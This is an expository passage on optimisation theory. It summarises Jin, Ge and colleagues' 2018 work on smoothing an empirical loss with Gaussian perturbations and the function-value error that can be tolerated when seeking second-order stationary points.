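One can also smooth during the search without changing the objective in advance. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, assume only that the sample loss f differs from a smooth expected loss F by at most ν at every point. The sample loss may then have many shallow minima that F lacks. Their method draws a Gaussian vector z with variance s² in each direction and uses

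z·(f(x + z) − f(x))/s²

as a stochastic gradient. On average this is the gradient of f after blurring it over a distance s in each direction, which levels out the shallow minima. The method averages many such estimates and adds a little noise to leave saddles.

If the available function values differ from those of F by at most ν, an algorithm can find an ε-second-order stationary point of F using polynomially many of them, provided ν is below a constant times √(ε³/ρ)/d. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and d = 100, this limit is about 10⁻⁵, ignoring the constant. Jin and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm using polynomially many function values can tolerate a larger error. With unlimited function values, the tolerable error rises to order √(ε³/ρ), the same order as the decrease available at a point with a curvature of −√(ρε).
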